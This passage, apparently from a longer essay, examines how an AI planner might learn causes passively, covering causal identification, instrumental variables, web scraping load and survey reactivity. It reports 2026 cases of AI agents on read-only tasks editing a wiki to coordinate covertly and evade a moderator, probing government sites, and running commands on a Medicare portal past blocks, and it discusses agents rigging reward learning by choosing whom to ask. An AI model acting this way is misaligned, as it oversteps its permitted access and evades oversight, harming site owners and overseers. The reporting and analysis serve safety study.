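Bareinboim and colleagues warn against reading their theorem as a general impossibility result. It rules out getting causal answers from observations alone, but people often also know something about how a system works. A quantity is *identifiable* if it can be computed from the available kind of data under stated assumptions. Pearl's formal definition requires that any two models that satisfy the assumptions and produce the same observations also give the same answer. Models A and B produce the same observations but give different answers. If we assume that antibiotics were prescribed before any infection began and that no hidden cause is at work, only model A fits.

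Given a causal diagram, a mechanical procedure can determine whether an effect is identifiable. Pearl's *do-calculus* consists of three rules for rewriting an expression that contains a "do". If the rules can remove every "do", the resulting expression can be estimated from observations. Huang and Valtorta (2012), in *Pearl's Calculus of Intervention Is Complete*, proved that the rules are sufficient for every identifiable effect. *Causal Discovery and Prediction* (2023) describes an algorithm that either carries out the rewriting or reports that it is impossible. Shpitser and Pearl (2012) note in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* that every effect is identifiable if the diagram has no hidden common causes.

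Suppose the planner is assessing whether single rooms prevent infections. In this invented example, 40% of patients are severely ill, and staff put 80% of these patients in single rooms but only 20% of the others.

| Infection rate | Single room | Shared room |
|---|---|---|
| Severely ill patients | 10% | 15% |
| Other patients | 2% | 3% |
| All patients, as recorded | 7.8% | 4.7% |
| All patients, adjusted for illness | 5.2% | 7.8% |

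The recorded averages make single rooms look dangerous because most of the patients in them are severely ill. The adjusted row uses the same 40:60 mix of patients for each type of room, following the formula P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z), where z is severity. By this calculation, single rooms reduce the risk of infection by 2.6 percentage points. The result is correct if severity is the only thing that influences both a patient's room and the risk of infection.

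A planner can sometimes estimate an action's effect from observation even when an important cause is hidden. Suppose single rooms prevent infections only by reducing contact with other patients, and the hospital logs those contacts. The planner can estimate how rooms affect contacts, then how contacts affect infections among patients in the same type of room, and combine the two estimates. This *front-door* method works if the hidden cause affects contacts only through the choice of room. Such methods matter most where an experiment would be wrong. *Generalization of Pearl's Front-Door Criterion* (2026) gives the example of how stress during pregnancy affects the fetus, which nobody may measure by deliberately putting pregnant women under stress.

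### Natural experiments

In a *natural experiment*, an event unrelated to the inquiry puts people into different conditions more or less at random. In 1854 the physician John Snow compared London houses, often on the same street, that got their water from two different companies. One company drew from a polluted stretch of the Thames, the other from further upstream. Cholera killed far more people in the houses with the polluted water. Snow hadn't assigned anyone to a company, so his inquiry exposed nobody to cholera.

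The hospital planner could use the fact that a single room is sometimes free when a patient arrives and sometimes not. Suppose this happens half the time and has nothing to do with how ill the patient is. When a room is free, 64% of patients get one. When none is free, 24% get one later. The infection rates are 5.56% and 6.60%. A free room therefore lowers the infection rate by 1.04 points and raises the chance of a single room by 40 points. Dividing the first change by the second gives

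1.04 / 0.40 = 2.6 percentage points

for a patient who gets a single room because one was free. This matches the adjusted figure, but the planner did not need to know how ill anyone was.

Statisticians call the free room an *instrumental variable*. It must affect which room patients get, which the planner can check in the records. It must also be unrelated to the patients' other risks and affect infections only through the choice of room, which are harder to check. Rooms tend to be free when a hospital is quiet, and nurses on a quiet ward have more time to wash their hands. If the extra handwashing accounts for half of the 1.04 points, the true effect of a single room is 1.3 points, half the estimate. Dividing by 0.40 multiplies any such error by 2.5.

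The planner can also use only the natural experiments that happen to occur. Here, it learns nothing from patients whom staff would always put in a single room, because a vacancy doesn't change whether they get one. If the planner arranged the vacancies itself, it would be running a probe, even if the resulting records looked like those of a natural experiment.

### When the shape of the data reveals direction

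Models A and B were indistinguishable partly because every variable was normally distributed and every relationship was linear. Other distributions or relationships can reveal which way an arrow points. Let X be the roll of one die and let Y be X plus the roll of a second die. Whatever X is, Y is spread evenly over six values, so Y looks like X plus independent noise. In the other direction, the noise in X would have to depend on Y, because X must be 6 if Y is 12 but could be anything from 1 to 6 if Y is 7. A planner that saw only pairs of X and Y could conclude that the arrow runs from X to Y.

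Curved relationships often leave a similar trace, even when the noise is normally distributed. A small range of Y corresponds to a wide range of X where the curve is nearly flat, and to a narrow range where it is steep. These methods are relevant to hospitals because infection counts are rarely normally distributed and rarely depend linearly on their causes.

These methods don't contradict the causal hierarchy theorem, because they assume that the noise is additive and independent of the cause. Without that assumption, one could always construct a strange mechanism that produces X from Y with exactly the right spread. The assumption is plausible for dice, but harder to defend for a hospital ward where the sickest patients also have the most variable outcomes. A hidden common cause can also mislead these methods. If the data are close to normally distributed, the traces are faint and the planner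 may need many records to detect them.

### Experiments that other people have already run

Many records describe experiments, so a reader can learn the results without repeating the intervention. Pearl discusses when such results apply elsewhere. For example, a trial in Los Angeles might measure a treatment's effect in each age group. If age is the only relevant difference between Los Angeles and New York, where people are older on average, the effect in New York is the average of those effects, weighted by each group's share of New York's population.

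The same calculation applies to the single rooms. Suppose a trial elsewhere, in which 40% of patients were severely ill, found reductions of five points for those patients and one point for the others, an average of 2.6 points. In a region where only 20% of patients are severely ill, the average reduction is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 points. The right weighting depends on why the places differ. Pearl derives another formula for places that differ in something the treatment itself changes, such as a biological marker of the disease. He objects to ordinary meta-analysis for "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas".

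Reading about experiments can also teach a system how to experiment. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, trained agents only to imitate an expert. The expert set each of five variables in turn, worked out which influenced which, and then used the result to maximise one of them. In the training examples, variable D never influenced variable E, even indirectly. In the test it did, and the agents discovered this through their own experiments and earned close to the best possible reward. In a version with ten variables, they learned to experiment only on the five that a cue marked as relevant, even when they had never seen that combination of five.

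The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict the next word. After four worked examples, it could experiment to find out which feature of an object mattered, even when that feature had never been the right answer in the examples. It succeeded only when the examples included explanations or reasoning.

These results suggest that a system which learns from text can do more than repeat causal facts it has read. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the data in a paper do not become observational because we read it instead of writing it. But their agents still had to intervene in the test, and a follow-up confirmed that watching was not enough. Passive training taught the agents how to find new facts, but not the facts themselves. Knowing how to find them may let a planner run fewer and better experiments. The test systems were also small, with no feedback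 loops and few possible experiments.

### What current language models can do

A planner built on a language model could ask the model which variables cause which, but the model may answer correctly only because it has seen the dataset before. *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks* (2025) raises this objection to earlier tests and recommends combining language models with observational data. Its own tests used GPT-4-Turbo and a Llama 3.1 model, so its scores are weak evidence about the models of 2026.

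In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on invented systems whose output had dropped, such as a greenhouse or a hospital ward. Each system had about 25 controls, and the researchers assigned their causal roles at random so that a model could not rely on what it had read. The model could take measurements or change controls in up to 15 experiments, and then had to recommend a repair and explain the cause. GPT-6 Astra gave an acceptable repair and explanation in 43% of cases, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. No model repaired more than 6% of the systems in which the drop had two independent causes.

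A simple procedure ranked the controls by their correlation with the output, then tested them in that order. It repaired 51% of the systems, almost as many as Astra's 53%, but was poor at explaining the cause. Correlations were a useful guide to what to test, even though a repair chosen from correlations alone usually fails in these systems. Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% in its first run to 56% when it could see the full history of its work instead of only its own notes and the latest result, so some of its failures came from not keeping track of evidence.

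When the models had already tried a working repair, they recommended one 95% of the time. Trying repairs first is reasonable in a simulation, but each trial changed the controls for 400 simulated units. On a real ward, the planner would have tried every failed repair, and then the working one, on patients before anyone approved a plan. Chen and colleagues caution that success in synthetic systems is not evidence that the models are ready for real scientific or policy settings. The test is also harder than hospital work in one respect, because it assigns causal roles at random, whereas a planner in a hospital could use medical knowledge, which is usually a better guide than chance.

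### A test before any probe

Before it proposes a probe, a planner could be required to state whether the quantity it needs is identifiable from existing data, under which assumptions, and who checks those assumptions. For example, if the health authority is considering a few dozen more single rooms, the planner would have to answer these questions before proposing a trial to measure how much the rooms would reduce infections.

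The quantity to estimate is the difference between P(infection | do(single room)) and P(infection | do(shared room)) for patients who would get the new rooms. The planner can identify it by adjustment if the records include everything that affects both a patient's room and the risk of infection. However, hospitals move infected patients into single rooms to isolate them, so rooms and infections affect each other. The planner can deal with this by counting only infections that began after the patient got the room, provided the dates are reliable.

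A nurse may also give a patient a single room because they look frail, without recording the reason. Whether a room is free is useful here because it doesn't depend on the nurse's impression. It also provides evidence about patients who get a single room only when one is free, the kind who would benefit from more rooms. These records would not be enough if the authority wanted to convert every ward. Infections spread between patients, so one person's risk depends on where everyone else sleeps, and data from mostly shared wards provide little evidence about a hospital with no shared rooms.

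The planner can check some of the assumptions itself. For example, a patient's room cannot affect infections the patient already had on arrival. If those infections are rarer on days when a room is free, the hospital is receiving different patients on those days and the comparison is biased. The planner needs people to check other assumptions. A bed manager knows how rooms are actually assigned, and a statistician who did not work on the plan can judge whether the diagram leaves something out. The planner shouldn't be the only judge of the records, because it could justify any probe by declaring them inadequate, or rush a plan through by declaring them sufficient.

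Not every doubt calls for a trial. Adjustment and the free rooms both give a reduction of 2.6 points, though the second figure falls to 1.3 if half of the free rooms' apparent benefit comes from quiet wards. If the authority would build the rooms for any reduction above one point, both 2.6 and 1.3 support building, and a trial that could only decide between those figures would not help the decision. If it requires two points, the decision depends on how much of the benefit comes from quiet wards. Even then, the planner should first use the staffing logs to compare days with the same number of nurses per patient.

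## Reading records, websites and databases

Reading a hospital's staffing logs can affect the hospital, depending on where the logs are stored. If the health authority already has a copy, the planner can search it a million times without anyone at the hospital noticing. If the logs exist only on the hospital's own server, that server has to process every search, and the staff who run it may react to what they see.

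### Copies held offline

A copy on a disconnected disk, like the Internet snapshot that Bostrom suggests for an oracle, is the best candidate for passive inquiry. Making the copy required at least one retrieval from the source, but reading it later involves no contact with the source.

Researchers used a copy in this way after AI agents filled an old public wiki with messages. Sydney Von Arx and three colleagues described the case on the website collusion.wiki in September 2026. They warn that the live wiki publicly logs every visitor's internet address, and they offer a copy from which they have tried to redact personal information. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, offers the same data as a 68-megabyte database, so anyone can study the messages without sending requests to the wiki.

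But a copy may be incomplete or out of date. The wiki did not keep very short edits, so a few of the deleted pages are unrecoverable. Suppose the planner also has a list of which hospital taps carry bacteria, and one entry in twenty changes each month. After a year, about 54% of the entries will never have changed (0.95¹² ≈ 0.54). The relation between single rooms and infections probably changes much more slowly, so five-year-old records may be nearly as good as this week's for that question.

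A web archive works like an offline copy when it serves a stored page, but some archives also fetch pages on demand. Researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit lab, found that agents had used this feature of a Portuguese archive to send requests to live websites. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the agents were seeking public data, but the live sites still had to respond to the requests.

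### What a request does to a server

RFC 9110, the standard that defines how browsers and websites communicate, classes some types of request as "safe". The most common is GET, which a browser sends when somebody opens a page. A program that sends a safe request neither asks for nor expects a change on the server, but one may still occur. The server may record the visit, increment a counter or charge an advertiser for showing an ad. Badly designed software may delete or edit something in response to a GET request, and the program that sent it may have no way of knowing.

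Every request also uses some of the server's capacity. In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random and take a random time to answer. If the server can answer μ requests a second and receives λ, each request takes 1/(μ − λ) seconds on average, including the wait. When μ is 100 and other people are sending 50 requests a second, the average is 0.02 seconds. A planner that adds nine more a second raises it to about 0.024, a change too small for people to notice. If other people are already sending 90 a second, the same nine requests raise the average from 0.1 seconds to a full second. At 100 or more requests a second, the queue grows without limit.

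The same reading can therefore have a negligible effect one day and cause harm another, depending on traffic the planner doesn't see. The planner can at least time the server's responses and slow down when they start to take longer.

Most servers then log the request, typically with the time, the address it came from and the page requested. Usually only the owner can see the log, but Vanderbilt University has a public page of website statistics. In *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*, the journalist Beatrice Nolan (2026) reports that agents requested a single campus news address there tens of thousands of times. In doing so, they wrote their queries for crime data, along with one user's access key, into a log that anyone could read.

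A planner can also change people's behaviour without asking them anything, even if its reading is recorded only in a private log. If a hospital's staff see in the log that the health authority's planner has been reading their pages on hand hygiene, they may guess that an inspection is coming and tighten their routines.

### Libraries and museums under load

Site owners also respond to the load itself. The GLAM-E Lab, a joint project of the University of Exeter and New York University, works with galleries, libraries, archives and museums on open access to their collections. In April 2025 it surveyed institutions about bots that collect AI training data. Weinberg (2025) reports in *Are AI Bots Knocking Cultural Heritage Offline?* that 39 of the 43 respondents had seen a recent increase in traffic. Of those, 27 blamed AI training bots, and another seven thought bots might be contributing. Many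 noticed the increase only when it overwhelmed their service and took the collection offline.

Weinberg warns that institutions with problems were more likely to respond, so the survey can illustrate the damage but can't show what share of all collections is affected. Few respondents had tracked bots before the trouble started, which makes their explanations of it less certain.

Website owners can list the pages that bots should avoid in a file called robots.txt, but Weinberg found that AI bots largely ignore it. Many institutions therefore block traffic by internet address or by country. They are reluctant to require a login, partly because that would burden welcome users and defeat the purpose of an open collection. Heavy reading by bots can reduce other people's access, because measures against it may also obstruct independent researchers who use similar methods on a much smaller scale.

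*Library IT vs. the AI bots* (Panitch, 2025) describes a similar experience at the library of the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. In early December 2024, staff and students began to get error messages from the online catalogue. It normally handled about 100 simultaneous searches in a busy period, but was now getting 500 or more. About 15 searches had combined the words "Finnish" and "music" in all of November, compared with 11,329 on December 4 alone, which came from thousands of different addresses.

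The library's staff set up rules to reject suspiciously complicated searches, which worked for a week. When the traffic resumed from China, they banned nearly two million addresses in a few days, but the traffic then resumed from elsewhere. By mid-January, a new firewall was blocking most of it. The catalogue never went down entirely, but stopping the first wave had taken at least seven people almost a full week of work each.

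The bots caused the disruption only by reading catalogue records, without editing any. They read inefficiently, spending days retrieving the same records by different routes, when one export of the catalogue would probably have served them better. The library could not confirm who had sent the bots, but the consensus among its peers at other institutions is that the bots were collecting training data.

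A planner needs far less data than a crawler that tries to collect everything, but it can still make many requests. Daily infection counts for 40 hospitals over ten years come to 146,000 figures. If each figure has its own page, the planner has to make 146,000 requests. The same data in a single file, at 50 bytes per figure, would take up about seven megabytes.

### A wiki that became a message board

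The agents that Von Arx and her colleagues traced in 2026 had the seemingly passive task of looking up facts on the web, usually in five rounds. In one example on collusion.wiki, an agent had almost 16 minutes for the opening question, then a break of more than 43 minutes in which it could search and prepare without knowing what would come next. For a later question it might have only 65 seconds. Many agents got questions that others had already answered, so another agent's notes could be very valuable.

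The agents were supposed to have read-only access to the internet. According to Willison, the restriction seems to have relied on the assumption that GET requests cannot change anything, which is false for some old wiki software.

The agents settled on a German-language wiki that people had edited only 20 times in the last decade. They began posting on May 24, and a moderator noticed the posts on June 2 and cleaned up what looked like spam. On June 16 the agents began coordinating in large numbers, and over the next week they made about 13,000 edits, sharing answers and ways around their restrictions. When one agent noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, it made a backup page whose name began with "ZZZ". The edits stopped on June 22, the day after OpenAI employees apparently first visited the wiki, then resumed for a last burst on July 1 and 2.

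Von Arx and her colleagues found about 18,000 posts in all, most of which survive in the wiki's edit history. The task did not require writing anything, but a volunteer had to clean up afterward. The agents also made nearly 30 edits to a chemistry wiki that a high school teacher had built.

The moderator saw the posts after nine days, but the public didn't learn where they came from until September 4. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports that OpenAI confirmed the incident only after Reuters revealed it. The company did not say when it found out. It called the incident misalignment, meaning that an AI system failed to follow human intentions.

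The researchers could read what the agents posted but not their private reasoning, and were unsure whether the task was part of training or testing. This limits what anyone can conclude about the agents' motives, but it doesn't weaken the evidence that they edited the wiki, because the edits are public.

### Probes during ordinary searches

Later in September, Transluce published evidence that agents had tried to break into websites while looking for public data. The evidence, presented in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026), comes from the public records of a service that loads web pages to check them for security threats. Agents had apparently been using the service to get around limits on their own access. The table combines this evidence and Transluce's follow-up on North American government sites with details from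 Mint's *OpenAI rogue agents targeted govt and varsity websites in US, Australia* and Bot Mutiny's *AI Agents Probed US Education Department and Canadian Archive Sites, Researchers Say* (2026).

| Site | Date in 2026 | What the agents were looking for | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of New Mexico's digital library | May 25–26 | A photograph | Sent seven probes for security flaws after normal requests failed |
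| Data USA, which publishes US government data | May 28 | Education data | Sent 12 probes after getting errors |
| Library and Archives Canada | May | Divorce statistics | Made a rudimentary hacking attempt |
| US Department of Education | June 17 | School statistics | Sent more than 200,000 requests, including a basic hacking attempt |
| Australian Institute of Health and Welfare | June 20–21 | Pharmaceutical data | Sent probes that a firewall blocked, then took a public file from a server meant for testing |

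Trying to find a security flaw fully counts as a probe. The hacking attempt at the Department of Education followed 40 seconds of requests that had odd codes in place of state names. Transluce's researchers could not tell what those requests were for.

None of the attempts in the table seems to have succeeded, and the researchers found no sign that the agents had reached non-public data at these sites. But the public records are incomplete. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that agents also tried to open an account with the page-checking service. Requests made through an account can be private, so the researchers cannot rule out successful attempts they could not see.

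It is also less certain who ran these agents than who ran those in the wiki case. Cable and colleagues link the probes of Data USA and the Australian institute to the group of agents that OpenAI has confirmed as its own, but do not make the same direct link for New Mexico. They say the two attempts on North American government sites are consistent with earlier activity by OpenAI's agents, but do not confidently attribute them to the company.

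The load on the Department of Education was probably modest. The 200,000 requests would average a little over two per second if spread evenly over a day, and the department found no evidence of an effect on its services. But it checked only because Transluce informed it on September 25, 100 days after the event. The findings about the New Mexico library and Data USA became public on September 23, about four months after the probes.

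### The Medicare statistics portal

The most serious known case of this kind happened on June 18, 2026 (early June 19 in Australia). An OpenAI model researching public medical spending used a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Anyone can download summary figures from the portal without an account, but the model also gained access to non-public files.

OpenAI gave its fullest account in a September 10 email to Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. In the email, quoted in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the company accepted that its model had found a way to run commands on the server without an account or password. The model read parts of internal program files and settings, obtained a list of files, and could "create and read back a small test file on the server." OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model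 accessed patients' records or credentials, deleted data or kept a way back in.

The Australian government described the event more harshly. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said the agent had found a way around blocks that told it "no". Albanese also said the model had written files to an internal server. According to Novaknown's *OpenAI Model Accessed Medicare Portal, Notified Australia 84 Days Later* (2026), OpenAI's published account at that time did not corroborate this. The company had told the press only that its model had accessed summary health statistics and internal file names.

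The email largely settles whether the model wrote anything, since OpenAI accepts that the model created one small test file. A test file is itself a probe, because its purpose is to find out whether writing works. The government had launched a forensic investigation, which was left to determine whether there were other files. Both sides say there is no evidence that the model reached patients' records, and Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the impact relatively minor.

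Marles also said that the agents' contact with three other Australian sites appeared to be "entirely normal". One was the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, where Cable and colleagues had found the blocked probes. According to both accounts, the agents obtained only public information there, but a site owner who checks only what data was taken could miss the attempt to get in.

OpenAI had documented the Medicare incident internally by August 12, but did not tell Services Australia until 84 days after it happened. OpenAI's email went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff found it a day later. On September 15, they confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline. The minister responsible asked for the data to be moved to another government platform. The model's search for statistics had led the portal's owner to cut off other users' access to that source, at least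 for a time.

At a parliamentary hearing on October 6, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and said the company should have notified those affected much sooner. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he agreed the breach "might not have been discovered" without the company's email. If the model had put its figures into a plan, and a board had read that plan on July 1 while deciding whether to ratify it, the board could not have learned about the breach from the portal's owner, who didn't know about it for another ten weeks.

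### Were these failures of reading?

A defender of passive inquiry could reply that reading itself is harmless and that these incidents reveal faults in how OpenAI trained and restricted its agents. Editing a wiki and creating a file on a server are not reading, and an agent that gave up when a site refused its request would have done neither. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the Australian breaches accidental and said they occurred while it was evaluating the model.

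The history of the behaviour gives this reply some support. The earliest requests that Cable and colleagues found, from November 2025, may have been simple lookups. On March 6, an agent that could not get Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried one workaround after another, and by May agents were probing for security flaws. Cable and colleagues say this progression is consistent with agents learning the behaviour over one or more training runs, though it does not prove it. If they did learn it that way, different training might remove it.

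Breaches may also be rare. OpenAI's review covered billions of evaluation and training runs, and the company has informed more than 100 organisations of incidents. These figures suggest that most runs did not end in a break-in, but they don't give a rate, because one organisation may have had contact with thousands of agents and the review is unfinished.

The reply does not apply to the North Carolina library, where the bots only read. Restricting an agent to reading is also harder than the reply suggests. OpenAI apparently limited its agents to a kind of request that is supposed to change nothing, but whether it does change anything depends on software that other people wrote, sometimes decades ago. A developer can't inspect every site its agents might visit.

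A planner will also often have a reason to go further when a site refuses it access, because a missing figure that could change its recommendation is as useful after the refusal as before. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a cybersecurity test, so their methods at least resembled their task. The agents in Transluce's cases were looking for photographs and school statistics, so an agent's search can be harmful even when its question is harmless.

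On balance, the reply is right about the most serious acts, since an agent doesn't need to break into a server to look up a statistic. But by that reasoning, the safety of live reading depends on the agent's training and the limits around it, and in 2026 a leading AI developer got both wrong for months.

### When reading stays passive

The hospital planner that needs 146,000 daily infection counts should therefore look for a file that already exists. Reading an offline copy is passive towards the hospitals, however often the planner reads it. It is passive towards patients only if the file leaves out whatever they would not want the planner to see. That is easy here because daily totals do not need names. The planner should also state the date of the copy so people can judge whether the figures are too old for the decision.

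If there is no file, pages stored in a web archive are the next best source. Reading them puts no load on the hospitals' servers as long as the planner doesn't trigger a new capture, but the archive's server still has to handle the requests.

Live reading can be passive too, but it has to meet more conditions:

- The owner allows automated access, and the planner follows any limits that the owner has set.
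- The site has capacity to spare. At one request every two seconds, 146,000 requests take about 81 hours, so going slowly delays the plan by only a few days.
- The request changes nothing beyond an ordinary log entry. The planner can rely on this for a published data service more than for an old site that lets visitors edit pages.
- The request contains nothing private, and whoever reads the log will not change their behaviour because of it.

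The last condition is the hardest to check from outside. It is likely to hold when the planner downloads national statistics that thousands of people use, and much less likely when it repeatedly opens one ward's page.

Even when all of these conditions hold, the planner needs a rule for failed requests. It may repeat a request once after an ordinary error, since pages sometimes fail to load. If the site requires a password, blocks the planner or returns the same error again, the planner should stop and report what is missing. Changing the input to see whether the server reacts differently is a probe, even if the data behind it is public. A person at the hospital may be able to send the file, but asking for it might affect what that person does next.

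## Asking people questions

A planner that asks a nurse for a missing file also tells her that somebody is interested in it. *Reactivity* is the change in people or organisations caused by observing, questioning or testing them. Psychologists use a narrower term, the *question-behaviour effect*, for when asking people about a behaviour changes whether they do it.

Suppose the hospital planner asks the nurse how likely she is to get a flu vaccination this winter. If she meant to get one but forgot, the question reminds her. If she has never thought about it, she has to form a preference on the spot and may stick to it. She may also take the question as a sign of what the health authority is considering, guess that vaccination is about to become compulsory, and warn her colleagues. That guess doesn't depend on a weak memory or will, and a nurse who reasons well is more likely to make it.

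A study of car buyers provides some evidence about how questions affect attention. Fitzsimons and Morwitz (1996) found that when current owners were asked whether they intended to buy a car, their purchases matched their opinions of the brands more closely. First-time buyers who were asked became more likely to choose brands with a large market share. Perhaps the question brought to mind what people already thought or knew about brands, which for first-time buyers was mostly the famous names.

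But nobody has shown how much each route contributes. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, tested several explanations against 116 published results, including that questions make attitudes easier to recall and that people feel uncomfortable when they fall short of their own standards. They found little support for any of these explanations.

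### How large and how lasting the effects are

Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993) found in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior* that asking people once whether they intended to buy a product made them more likely to buy it later. Asking repeatedly made people with little intention of buying even less likely to buy. Both effects were weaker among people who already had experience with the product. A planner that asks reluctant staff about the same proposal every week might therefore make them more reluctant.

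The effect also occurs outside shops. *Being surveyed can change later behavior and related parameter estimates* (Zwane, Zinman and colleagues, 2011) compared households that had and had not completed a survey, in three field studies of health and two of small loans. Being surveyed increased the use of water treatment products and the take-up of medical insurance, but the researchers found no effect on borrowing. Frequent surveys about diarrhoea also biased their estimates of how much cleaner source water helped. This could happen if the questions led families to treat their water at home, leaving less for the cleaner source to improve. A World Bank blog post on the study relays an anecdote from staff of an Indonesian survey, who said taking part had influenced what families named their babies.

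Estimates of the average effect have shrunk. Wood and colleagues put it at 0.24 standard deviations. *Asking questions changes health-related behavior* (Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues, 2020) pooled 43 randomised trials with about 104,000 participants and found an effect of 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.09). If half of a group would do something without being asked about it, an effect of 0.24 raises that share to about 61%, and an effect of 0.06 to about 53%, by a standard conversion.

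Even 0.06 may be too high. The six trials with protocols registered in advance, which makes a disappointing result harder to hide, averaged −0.02, while the other 37 averaged 0.09. Miles and colleagues also found signs that journals had published positive results more readily. They still think the effect is real, though small and inconsistent. Because it is inconsistent, an average near zero does not mean that every question is harmless. Five trials on physical activity averaged 0.21, and two tiny ones on flossing averaged 0.50.

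Nickerson and Rogers, in *Do You Have a Voting Plan?*, describe an experiment during the 1984 US election in which asking undergraduates whether they intended to vote raised their turnout by 23 percentage points. Smith, Gerber and Orlich (2003), in *Self-prophecy effects and voter turnout*, repeated the experiment with a larger group that was more like the American electorate and found no evidence of an effect.

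J-PAL's *Self-Prophecy Effects and Voter Turnout in the United States* describes an experiment in which interviewers phoned voters in a New England town just before a presidential primary in March 2000 and drew cards to decide what to ask each one. One group predicted whether they would vote, one gave the most important reason for voting, one did both, and a control group answered only two demographic questions. Turnout among the 1,160 voters did not differ significantly between the groups, regardless of voting history.

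This is good evidence against an effect of 23 points, but weak evidence against a small one. If the four groups were about equal in size, the margin of error for a difference between two of them could be as large as eight points. The interviewers also asked everyone, including the control group, whether they knew where and when to vote, and told those who did not. So the experiment could measure what the prediction added to the call, but not the effect of the call itself.

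It is less clear how long such effects last. Wood and colleagues cite a study in which 26% of students who had been asked about their intentions reported exercising two months later, compared with 14% of the others, and mention effects up to a year after the question. Wilding, Conner and colleagues (2018), in *Using the question-behavior effect to change multiple health behaviors*, cite an 18% drop in drinking after twelve months. These single results warrant caution. When Miles and colleagues pooled eight trials on drinking, they found an effect of 0.03, which they could not distinguish from zero.

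For one nurse and one question, the change is usually negligible, but the changes can add up across a survey of 10,000 staff. Two trials on vaccination found an average effect size of 0.07. If half the staff would have had the flu vaccine anyway, an effect of that size would mean about 320 extra vaccinations. A survey about resigning would probably have less effect, because Wood and colleagues found larger effects for behaviour that is easy and socially desirable.

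The planner could measure the effect of asking by leaving a randomly chosen group unasked, but detecting a small effect requires very large groups. For the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 53%, each group needs more than 4,000 people, which may be more than the region's whole nursing staff.

### Choosing whom to ask

So far the planner has asked about facts while its goal stayed the same. Many AI systems also learn their goals from people, so an answer can change how the system scores its own success. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that learn a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes, while already acting to increase the score.

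In one example, a child asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and accepts the first answer. Reward is easier to earn as a banker (10) than as a doctor (1). If the mother will say "banker" and the father will say "doctor", the child can choose its own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

Formally, a history *h* is the complete record of what the agent did and observed. A learning process ρ gives each reward function R a probability P(R | *h*, ρ) at the end of that history. The agent follows a policy π and has a prior belief ξ about which environment μ it is in. The average reward function it has learned is

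e(*h*) = Σ_R P(R | *h*, ρ) · R

The process is *unriggable* if, starting from any partial history *h*ₘ, the expected result

Σₕ P(*h* | *h*ₘ, π, ξ) · e(*h*)

is the same for every policy π. Otherwise it is *riggable*, and the agent can push what it expects to learn in a direction it prefers. The process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule η assigns reward functions to environments so that

P(R | *h*, ρ) = Σ_μ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | *h*, ξ)

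In that case the environment determines the right goal, and the agent can only find out which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes can be influenced. Suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. Each answer then has a 50% chance whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still determines the goal, and no fact about the world makes either answer correct.

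Armstrong and colleagues turned the example into a small grid. The agent could walk to either parent, to some money (worth 10 to a banker) or to a stethoscope (worth 1 to a doctor), and each step lowered its score by 0.1. Until it asked a parent, it scored itself by an equal mixture of both goals. They compared this ordinary agent with a repaired one, whose correct goal was always whatever the mother would say.

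| What the parents would say | Type of process | What the ordinary agent did | Its true reward | Repaired agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Riggable | Went to the mother for an answer it could predict, then took the money | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Riggable | Avoided both parents and took the money | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Either answer, independently | Unriggable but influenceable | Asked the father, who was closer | 2.45 | 5.0 |
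| Either answer, but always the same | Uninfluenceable | Asked the father | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When both parents would say "doctor", the ordinary agent had enough information to predict the answer, but hearing that answer would have lowered its score. By its own calculation, it earned 4.9 by not asking. The third comparison is weaker evidence because the researchers had decided that the mother was right, so an agent that listened to the father was bound to do worse by that standard.

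The same problem can arise when the agent can ask either of two people who review plans for the health authority. If it asks whether a plan should put speed or thoroughness first, reviewer A says "speed" with probability 0.8 and reviewer B says it with probability 0.2. The agent adopts the answer as its goal. It is good at making fast plans, so it can score 10 if the answer is "speed" but only 4 if the answer is "thoroughness".

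- Asking A is worth 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8.
- Asking B is worth 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 4 = 5.2.

It therefore asks A, although A knows no more than B. If A is on leave and waiting for her loses 3 points whatever the goal is, asking A is still worth 5.8, so the agent waits, even though waiting makes the plan worse by both standards. If the agent may also ask B whenever A says "thoroughness", and use B's answer instead, it ends up with "speed" 84% of the time. The board would then read, correctly, that a reviewer had asked for a fast plan.

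The repair that Armstrong and colleagues propose uses a counterfactual. They imagine telling an agent to maximise the reward that somebody will write in an envelope in an hour's time. The agent has a reason to write the note itself. If the instruction refers instead to what the envelope would have contained had nobody turned the agent on, then tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. In general, the designers fix a default policy π and define the goal as what the agent would have learned by following it:

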